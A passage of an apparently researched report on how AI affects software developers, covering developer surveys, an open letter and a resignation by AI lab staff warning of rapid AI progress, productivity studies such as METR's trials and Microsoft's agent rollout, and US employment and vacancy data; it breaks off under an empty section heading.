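A developer can be anxious about a career without expecting AI to end it, so Stack Overflow's 17% and Adaptavist's 54% need not conflict. TechRadar's *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer* attributes the anxiety in Adaptavist's survey to roles changing so much that developers feel they need different skills. TechRadar's article on the Stack Overflow survey doesn't give the question's wording or the number of respondents, so the 17% is hard to compare with earlier years, when Stack Overflow reported the share who felt safe. In 2025, 64% said AI was not a threat to their job, down from 68% in 2024, according to Tech Brew (2025).

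The State of Devs question doesn't mention AI. Of the 5,334 people who answered it, 440 thought a forced change of career very likely and 956 somewhat likely, a total of 26%. Some of them may have been thinking of the weak job market, since nearly one respondent in ten had lost a job to layoffs in the previous nine months. The 26% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of the survey's respondents who expected AI to force them out of their career.

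Giray and colleagues' figures match the executives' forecasts most closely, but they are also the oldest. Most of their respondents answered before about November 2025, when, by Willison's account, agents' first attempts at everyday coding became reliable. Among respondents who used AI, 62% named ChatGPT as one of their tools and only 16% named Claude. By the summer of 2026, 66% of agent users in Stack Overflow's survey used Claude Code, more than any other agent. People who have watched an agent build and test a whole feature might answer the replacement question differently from people who had mostly used a chatbot.

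### Keeping a job in a shrinking market

In Giray and colleagues' survey, 62% rejected the idea that AI would replace their role, and 54% expected fewer software jobs. Those figures add up to 116%, so at least about 16% of the respondents must have given both answers. (The minimum is approximate because slightly different numbers of people answered each question.)

Both answers can be reasonable. Suppose the company with ten developers will need only eight of them in five years and chooses the eight at random. Each developer has an 80% chance of staying, so each is right to think that the company will have fewer jobs and that they will probably keep theirs.

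The company could also shrink without dismissing anyone. If a tenth of its developers leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have about six left after five years. This would mostly hurt the people who would have filled the four missing posts, many of whom are still students and don't appear in surveys of working developers. The people in Giray and colleagues' sample had an average of 11.6 years' experience, and their most common role was project or team manager, so they had good reason to feel safer than a new graduate would.

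The respondents may still have been too optimistic about their own jobs. The survey didn't ask how many jobs they thought would disappear. Their answers are easy to reconcile if most expected a tenth of jobs to go, but harder if most expected half to go, since only 21% expected to lose their own role.

In the same survey, 79% agreed that AI would redefine their role rather than replace it. That answer is ambiguous, because a developer who becomes a product manager directing coding agents, as Klein imagines at SAP, could describe the change either way. JetBrains found that only 18% of developers called their local job market good, but that three in four would choose the same career again.

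### Comparing developers with their managers

To test fairly whether executives and developers disagree, researchers would need to ask both groups about the same forecast. Giray and colleagues came close, with 19 top executives among their 204 respondents, but they reported the answers about jobs only for the whole group. Nineteen executives would be too few anyway, because one changed answer would move their result by about five percentage points.

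In 2026 the software company Atlassian surveyed much larger groups, 1,155 developers and 405 heads of IT and development, about their experience of AI rather than their forecasts. According to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, 65% of developers and 72% of the leaders spent time correcting AI output that missed the target. Leaders were also more likely to spend at least four hours a week managing AI tools (57% against 49%). These results count against the idea that managers are optimistic because they never see AI's mistakes. However, a head of development works much closer to the code than the chief executive of a large company, and someone can spend hours correcting AI this year and still expect it to need no correction in 2028.

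The contrast between confident executives and doubtful developers therefore comes mostly from comparing individual executives' speeches with polls of thousands of developers. Reporters tend to quote executives who say something striking, while polls also include people with moderate views.

### Individual developers

Developers who agree about what AI can do may disagree about whether it is good for them. Simon Willison, who founded the open-source project Datasette, says AI has made his job "a lot more fulfilling", because he can finish projects alone that would once have needed a small team. Marc Backes, a senior engineer at the software company Directus, calls his work "definitely less fulfilling" now that he asks agents to solve the problems he used to enjoy. "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind," he says. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About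 Work and Burnout* (2026) quotes both men and notes that Willison has no manager. He gets all the benefit of his extra output, whereas an employee who becomes three times as productive may just get three times as much work.

Willison's experience is evidence about how much work AI can take over. He is enthusiastic about the change, but it could be bad for other developers. If one person can now do what used to take a small team, fewer people are needed to produce the same amount of software, and the profession could shrink.

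Despite his strong claim about coding at Anthropic, Boris Cherny thinks the company still needs engineers to direct the AI and deal with people. Matt Saunders, who leads Adaptavist's work on deploying and running software, puts more weight on technical skill, saying developers "still need hands-on experience to understand the code, solve problems" and make sound decisions. That experience seems to be getting harder to gain, since 63% of developers in Adaptavist's survey said AI had reduced how much they learn through hands-on coding. Saunders may be right about what developers need today, but his argument will weaken if agents become better than people at both writing and judging code.

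### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had more than 1,200. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

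The signatories' request was to prepare ways of coordinating later, not to slow down immediately, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some reports gave the impression that they wanted an immediate slowdown. An AFP article carried by ARY News, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), described the letter as a call for the government to help slow the release of the most advanced models.

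Mowshowitz also takes the letter as proof that many lab employees expect automated research to speed up AI soon and are "terrified" of the results. The text alone doesn't prove this, because it gives no date or probability, and someone who sees a 10% chance of runaway progress has good reason to want a way to slow it down. Mowshowitz himself praises the wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The signatories are also a minority of the labs' employees (Anthropic alone had 5,300 in September), and nobody knows how many of the others read the letter and disagreed with it.

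Some signatories added personal comments, which are better evidence of what they expect. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who has spent three years evaluating AI's abilities, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, said that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", the point at which AI's ability to build better AI sets off a chain reaction. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, thought the labs were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. These comments come from people who felt strongly enough to write them, but some of them measure AI progress for a living and say it has been faster than they expected.

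Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so it doesn't show a revolt of staff against their employers. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Sam Altman didn't sign, but in an interview published the same day he said the industry might have to slow down so that society could adapt. A few days earlier he had sounded at least as excited as his most alarmed staff when he told another podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The term usually refers to a hypothetical moment when technology surpasses human intelligence and control.

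### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, went further than the letter when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected that there would soon be "superhuman systems" that could "hack anything" and transform any field overnight, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He called for the labs to coordinate and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

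Coxon also said that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI reliably do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026) reported.

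Hubinger's 10% is an estimate of danger and gives only indirect evidence about timing. He considers the risk from current models low, so most of the 10% must come from much more powerful systems that he thinks could exist within ten years. The figure is consistent with a 90% chance of superintelligence by 2036 and a small chance that it kills everyone, or with a 20% chance of superintelligence by then and a large chance that it kills everyone. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026) adds that many researchers put the risk of extinction far lower or at zero, because they don't expect the sudden leap in abilities that the warnings assume.

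Coxon accused some executives and senior researchers of choosing cautious words in public while admitting to fear in private. Outsiders can't check what people say in private, but the accusation is compatible with a remark by Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise advanced AI. Marks said that the more senior people in the field are, the more worried they tend to be. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many people at OpenAI didn't fully grasp the scale of the risk, whereas people at Anthropic did but felt trapped, because they feared that a less careful competitor would overtake them if they slowed down.

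The dates in Coxon's public statements are not clearly earlier than his former employer's. He wrote "soon" and "by the end of the decade", while Amodei had said in January that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away. They disagreed more sharply about whether a responsible company should keep building it. Some people on social media suspected that Coxon's posts were part of a publicity campaign for regulation, but ASCII.jp found no independent evidence of one. Giving up a job at a leading lab to express a belief is also a greater sacrifice than signing a letter that the chief executive has signed too.

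### Both opinions in both groups

Each side includes both executives and practitioners. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says software developers are busier than ever, according to Blogspan's *KI und Entwickler*, while Altman thinks the singularity has begun. Among practitioners, Coxon expects superhuman systems soon, while Saunders stresses skills that developers still need. Saunders's view is the mildest of the four, because he expects the job to change a great deal and doubts only that people can do it well without understanding code.

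The two columns below also cover different subjects. Altman and Coxon describe how capable AI is becoming, and Huang and Saunders describe developers' work. Huang could be right about how busy developers are in 2026 even if Coxon is right about later AI systems.

| | Expects rapid change | Doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive** | Sam Altman, OpenAI: "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Jensen Huang, Nvidia: developers are busier than ever (paraphrase) |
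| **Practitioner** | Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic: "superhuman systems" will come soon | Matt Saunders, Adaptavist: developers "still need hands-on experience" |

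## How much faster does AI make software developers?

Developers usually report bigger gains from AI than researchers measure. Microsoft engineers who took up coding agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more changes than they would have otherwise. In October, Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model estimated that they got about 12 times as much work done with AI as without it. The two figures involve different tools and measure different things, and people have proved bad at judging how much time AI saves them.

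### METR's trial of early 2025

The best evidence of AI's effect on developers' speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

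Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined their tasks before the flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

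Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers judged fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they misjudged AI's effect in particular. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best, where they needed the least help. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

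The trial showed that experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, but not that AI slows developers in general. Becker and colleagues said their results were compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable models to do better even in the projects they had studied. The models they tested are nearly two years old, and several generations of agents have come out since.

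### The 2026 follow-up

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The last column of the table converts time into speed. For example, a developer who needs 18% less time works 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22 times as fast.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
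|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both later intervals include zero, so the raw data are consistent with AI making no difference. But METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these estimates suggest, because the trial was missing the people and tasks likely to gain most.

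More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people too. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One didn't submit tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared giving up AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

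Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up from a trial, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI. Even a perfectly run trial would then measure a saving of only 8%.

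Other problems were harder to correct. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Some developers struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they did something unrelated while the agent worked.

A reanalysis of the data fits METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could apparently predict, at least partly, where AI would help, so the tasks they held back would probably have raised the average. But 12% is modest, so if the true average was large, AI must have sped up the missing tasks by far more than that.

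Developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it speeds them up either. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down. People may prefer working with AI because it is easier.

METR said in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the newer models cause "material acceleration" but that its method had become unreliable. One alternative is to assign each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole study. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

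### Microsoft's rollout of coding agents

Companies can avoid the problem of refusals by studying what happens when their engineers start using a tool. The most informative study of this kind, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), followed Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents controlled by typed commands, in the week of 5 January 2026.

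The researchers estimated how many changes these engineers would have merged without the agents, using 15 months of the engineers' earlier work and the output of colleagues who never used either tool. The comparison with colleagues allowed for holidays and other events that affected everyone. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24% more changes than estimated (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis with a fictitious rollout date in October 2025 and found a difference of −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero.

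The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance. An earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor found that their gain disappeared by the third month. Code in those projects also became more complex, which contributed to the later slowdown. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the newer agents are better. They also point out that the Cursor study averaged over whole projects, where less enthusiastic users may have diluted the early gain as they joined.

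Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors for several years before the agents arrived, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to older AI tools. The gain over having no AI at all could be larger. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and those who started in the first week may have been unusually well placed to benefit.

Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, engineers merged 15% more changes in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five days or more. The researchers describe this as an association rather than a causal effect. The 50% figure is a poor guide to what constant use would achieve. An engineer on holiday uses no agent and merges nothing, so the same pattern could appear even if the agents were useless.

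Junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers, who merged about 21% more when they used AI three days a week. In older field experiments with 4,867 developers, earlier AI assistants increased completed tasks by 26%, also with larger gains for the less experienced, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). At Microsoft, the large gain among employees in their first year may be partly due to people learning their jobs.

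All three researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. This conflict of interest matters most for their comparison of the two tools, in which Copilot CLI's users gained 25% and Claude Code's gained 11%. Engineers weren't randomly assigned to the tools, so differences in the engineers or their tasks could explain the gap.

### More code and more working software

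A merged change can be trivial, unnecessary or broken, so merging 24% more changes doesn't mean producing 24% more useful software. Researchers haven't agreed on a better measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five. They concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple claim that holds in every setting.

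The largest dataset on quality comes from Faros AI, which analyses companies' engineering records. By May 2026 the dataset covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that individual developers were still producing more, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. *Vibe Coding* should be read with some caution, because it wrongly says that METR's follow-up found essentially the same result for the original developers.

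Even if the Faros figures are right, fast growth in incidents doesn't necessarily cancel the gain, because incidents may have been rare to begin with. Suppose a team used to merge 100 changes a month, two of which caused failures. With AI it merges 125, and the failure rate doubles to 4%, or five failures. The team now merges 120 sound changes instead of 98, but also has three more failures. It is better off if the harm from one failure is less than the benefit of about seven sound changes. That may be true of an internal dashboard but is unlikely for a payment system.

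Code can pass automated tests and still not be ready for use. When METR (2025) had an AI agent attempt a few tasks from its first trial without human help, the code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. Developers therefore spend some of the time an agent saves them on reviewing and repairing its code.

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code for the second quarter of 2026, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Its commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Anthropic says it found no sign that the quality of its code had fallen, Inc. Russia reported, but outsiders can't inspect most of that code.

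Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated how much the extra code had increased the work of Anthropic's researchers. The simplest version of the calculation uses a standard economic formula for output that depends on two kinds of work:

labour uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of working time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The exponent is below one because extra code is worth less when the thinking and experiments that go with it don't grow too. The answer hardly changes with different assumptions about how well code substitutes for other work. If the two substitute poorly, for example, researchers would have moved much of their time away from coding, so AI must have made them extremely fast at coding for them to produce eight times as much code.

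The weaker assumption is that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is inflated by a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, its real output grew about 4.4-fold. A version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with important code then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the code may also be barely useful, such as a web page for watching agents run that nobody would have built by hand. AI may help researchers with other work too, which would raise the estimate. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

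### What developers and lab staff report

Developers' own accounts are much more favourable. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) invited 4,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey in August 2026. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 89% said AI helped them get work done "a lot" or "quite a bit", and none chose "not at all".

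Fewer than one in ten of the people invited responded, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to. The researchers also asked only how much AI helped, so the answers can't be converted into a speed-up. When they asked what developers could now do that they couldn't before, 45% of the answers described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described work that had been out of reach or impractical. A trial that times familiar tasks would miss the second kind of benefit. Choudhuri and colleagues cite METR's first trial to warn that people's reports of their own speed "can be wrong even in direction".

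Anthropic's staff have given numbers, and the numbers have risen quickly:

| Model | Reported labour uplift | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 2.5x on average | 16 employees, with answers from 1.3x to 8x |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 4x on average | 130 people in a poll on Slack, the workplace chat service |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6x | Informal Slack polls |
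| Best internal model, October 2026 | About 12x | Informal Slack polls |

The last two figures come from METR's November report on Anthropic, which was mainly about the company's overall pace. The Indian Express gives the twelvefold figure as an average, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports it as "up to" 12 times. Taken literally, an average of 12 would mean that an employee now does in a month what would otherwise take a year.

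METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Infobae reports that employees had answered with little effort and that one person's gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that staff reported "dramatic uplift" but that their answers were "challenging to interpret".

METR has also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic cited in February 2026 as evidence that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the survey was weak evidence for this.

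### Why people overestimate their gains

To explore the reasons, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked.

AI can increase developers' speed more than the value of their work, because developers take on different tasks when AI makes those tasks faster. A developer might spend one hour of a 40-hour week having an agent build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand, and the other 39 hours on ordinary work without AI. All of that work would have taken 59 hours by hand, so the speedup is about 1.5x. But if the dashboard was worth only as much as an hour of ordinary work, the week produced no more value than it would have without AI.

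Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. In a third case, it thought agents were doing an impressive amount of work, but that speed or quantity described the gain better than value did. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or may have overcorrected.

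The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Respondents recalled that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold by March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial is a good reason to doubt the recollection.

### Why the reports may still track a real change

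A biased measure can still show a trend. If employees always claim twice their true uplift, a rise from six to 12 means the true figure doubled from three to six. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made this argument in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* about an earlier rise in Anthropic's surveys, from 1.25 to four in seven months. They think that staff probably overestimate their gains, but that the rise is still informative unless the overestimation has grown substantially.

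The overestimation may well have grown, because people can give better agents more side projects and count the hours those projects would have taken by hand. Kwa expects time spent on low-value uses of AI to distort the figures more as the uplift increases. Anthropic's polls have also varied in size and method. These problems could account for some of the rise from 1.25 to 12, but hardly all of it, because other evidence changed in the same direction. METR's returning developers went from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year, and Anthropic's code output more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

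Even forecasters who take the surveys seriously discount them heavily. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading labs about twice as fast, although Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that surveying employees who understand the different meanings of uplift would be more useful than polling an unbiased sample of everyone.

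### The range that the evidence supports

| People and work | Period | Labour uplift | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers on large projects they know well | Early 2025 | 0.72–0.98x | Randomised trial (Becker and colleagues) |
| Open-source developers | Late 2025 | 1.04–1.22x, probably too low | Randomised trial with missing tasks (METR) |
| Microsoft engineers who added agents to older AI tools | January–April 2026 | 1.15–1.34x | Merged changes (Murphy-Hill and colleagues) |
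| Technical workers in METR's survey | Early 2026 | 1.4–2x | Self-reported value (METR) |
| Anthropic researchers | Second quarter of 2026 | About 2–2.5x | Estimate from code output (Kwa) |

The most defensible estimate is an uplift of 1.2 to 1.5 for a professional developer at an established company in early 2026. This starts from Microsoft's 24%, adds something for the AI tools those engineers already had, and subtracts something for extra review and faults. People who direct agents for most of the day may have reached an uplift of two or more, especially at the AI labs.

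The speedup depends as much on the type of work as on the developer. Gains are probably smallest on large, old systems that the developer knows thoroughly, and largest on small new programs. In an early experiment, developers with AI built a simple web server 56% faster, but Becker and colleagues point out that few real jobs resemble that task and that the AI's training data probably included plenty of similar code.

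METR's trials and Microsoft's study all predate the models of late 2026, so today's gains are probably higher. Applying Kwa's formula to Anthropic's loosely defined 45-fold figure for the third quarter would give an uplift of nearly seven, but the result depends more on the formula's assumptions at such large multiples. A twelvefold gain is believable on particular tasks, such as those METR's developer could finish in two hours instead of 20, but none of the studies has measured a gain close to that across a person's whole job.

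## What has happened to software jobs so far?

If AI had made developers 1.2 to 1.5 times as productive by early 2026, a company could have produced the same amount of software with 17% to 33% fewer of them. US employment data show no fall of that size. The country had slightly more developers in 2025 than in 2024, and software job postings have risen since May 2025, though they remain far below their 2022 peak. Developers in their early twenties have done much worse, and AI may well be part of the reason. Across all industries, employers have attributed more than 142,000 job cuts to AI in 2026, but there is little evidence that AI was already doing the work of the people they dismissed.

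### Employment and pay

The United States had 1,717,800 software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Their median pay was more than two and a half times the median for all workers. The table compares these figures with those in the Bureau's previous edition, some of which come from O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

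| | Previous edition | August 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers employed | 1,693,800 (2024) | 1,717,800 (2025) |
| Median pay | $133,080 (May 2024) | $135,980 (May 2025) |
| Projected growth over ten years | 16% | 10% |
| Projected number of developers | 1,961,400 (2034) | 1,892,600 (2035) |

Employment rose 1.4% in a year, and median pay rose 2.2% before inflation. Lemire (2026) found in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. But these figures don't measure the newest agents' effect on jobs, because the pay data end about six months before agents, by Willison's account, became reliable at everyday coding.

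The Bureau has a separate category for computer programmers, who write code to other people's specifications and earn a median of $100,390. It expects their number to fall 7% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of automation, including AI, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026* (2026). The two projections reflect the distinction between writing code and doing a developer's whole job. Job titles can blur that distinction, because if a company starts calling its programmers developers, the count of programmers falls and the count of developers rises without any change in the work.

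Neither projection is strong evidence against the executives' forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects more developers because it expects more demand for AI, robotics, connected devices and security software. If AI could do a developer's entire job, that demand wouldn't keep developers employed. The Bureau also cut its ten-year growth forecast from 16% to 10% in a single year, so its projections can change considerably.

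More recent data cover industries rather than occupations. Employment in computer systems design and related services, which employs 29% of developers, fell 5% from its peak of 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million in September 2026 (Pallás 2026, *Good Night, and Good Luck*). The "information" sector has shrunk faster, losing 109,000 jobs in the year to November 2026 (Richter 2026). It includes software publishers, but also film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies, and Richter notes that many of its workers moved to similar jobs at workplaces in other categories.

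Unemployment among tech workers fell to 2.8% in October 2026, compared with 4.1% for the whole country, according to figures from the industry association CompTIA that Eoin Higgins of IT Brew reported. This rate may miss some of the people who have suffered most, because statisticians usually classify unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who has never found a first job therefore doesn't count as an unemployed tech worker.

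### Vacancies

The job site Indeed publishes an index of software development vacancies in the United States, with the level on 1 February 2020 set at 100. The November 2022 figure is calculated from the percentage fall Pallás gives.

| Date | Index | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2020 | 100 | Just before the pandemic |
| 28 February 2022 | 233.8 | Peak |
| 30 November 2022 | About 143 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
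| May 2025 | 61.1 | Lowest point |
| October 2026 | 78.1 | |

Just over half of the fall from the peak came before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't have caused that part. AI could have caused some of the rest, when the index dropped another 57%. But the chatbots of 2023 could do much less of a developer's work than today's agents can. Software vacancies have also risen 28% since May 2025, while the agents were improving fastest and vacancies across the whole economy were flat.

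Most of the recovery has been in senior jobs, which accounted for 71% of the growth in software vacancies between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying* (2026). Vacancies with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and the two groups overlap. Sneha Puri, an economist at Indeed, says businesses still want developers to supervise automated coding, refine products and help clients adopt the technology.

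International Business Times also reports that senior vacancies have risen 19% since January 2022, while entry-level ones have fallen 4%. Those numbers must cover many occupations, because software vacancies overall are far below their early 2022 level. They fit the same pattern but don't measure it among developers.

Vacancies are an imperfect guide to hiring. A company can fill ten positions from one advertisement or advertise a job it doesn't intend to fill. According to Pallás, the recruiting software company Greenhouse estimated that 18% to 22% of the postings on its platform were such "ghost jobs". The index tracks changes in employers' eagerness to hire better than it tracks how many people they hired. In October 2026 it was two-thirds below its peak, yet employment in computer systems design had fallen only 5%. Companies mostly responded to the slump by hiring fewer people rather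 than dismissing staff.

### Causes other than AI

The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates on 16 March 2022, about two weeks after software vacancies peaked, and took them from 0.08% to 5.33% in about a year and a half. Higher rates strongly affect software because a company pays developers now for a product that may earn money only years later. At an interest rate near zero, $1 million of revenue in five years is worth almost $1 million today. At 5.33% it is worth about $770,000, so a project that looked profitable may no longer be.

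Companies had also hired too many people. Software vacancies had more than doubled during the pandemic, so part of the collapse was a return to normal. In the Los Angeles Times article *California led the nation in job cuts last year* (2026), Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks announced job cuts, blamed some of the state's losses on the technology industry's "overhiring over the last decade".

A tax change made developers more expensive at the same time. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for software development costs over five years instead of taking it all at once. Suppose a start-up earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers' salaries. Before 2022, it would have had no taxable profit, but under the new rule it could owe tax on $800,000 or more. Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in July 2025. Pallás found no serious study of how much the rule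 had affected hiring.

The rise in vacancies since May 2025 makes it hard to argue that coding agents have been destroying developers' jobs on a large scale over the same period. But it doesn't prove that agents create jobs for developers, because the fall in interest rates from their peak and the end of the tax rule could also have raised vacancies.

Evidence on offshoring is thinner. If companies had moved young people's jobs abroad, young people's employment should have fallen mainly in jobs that people can do remotely. But in payroll data, it also grew more slowly in AI-exposed in-person jobs, such as bank teller. Offshoring therefore can't explain the whole pattern among young workers. The test is less informative about developers, whose work is among the easiest to do from another country.

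### Young workers in the Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence that people are losing jobs because of AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study by three Stanford University researchers (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They first published it in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

Their data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. They counted full-time workers under 70 at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and divided them into five groups. The most exposed group includes software development and many office jobs, and the least exposed includes cleaning and construction labour.

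From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110, if both started at 100). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across all ages and occupations in the sample grew by about 6%.

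The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their employers, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. The fall in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it. This is some of the best evidence that AI was involved, because there is no obvious reason why interest rates would affect these occupations differently from those where people mostly ask for help.

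### How well the result survives other explanations

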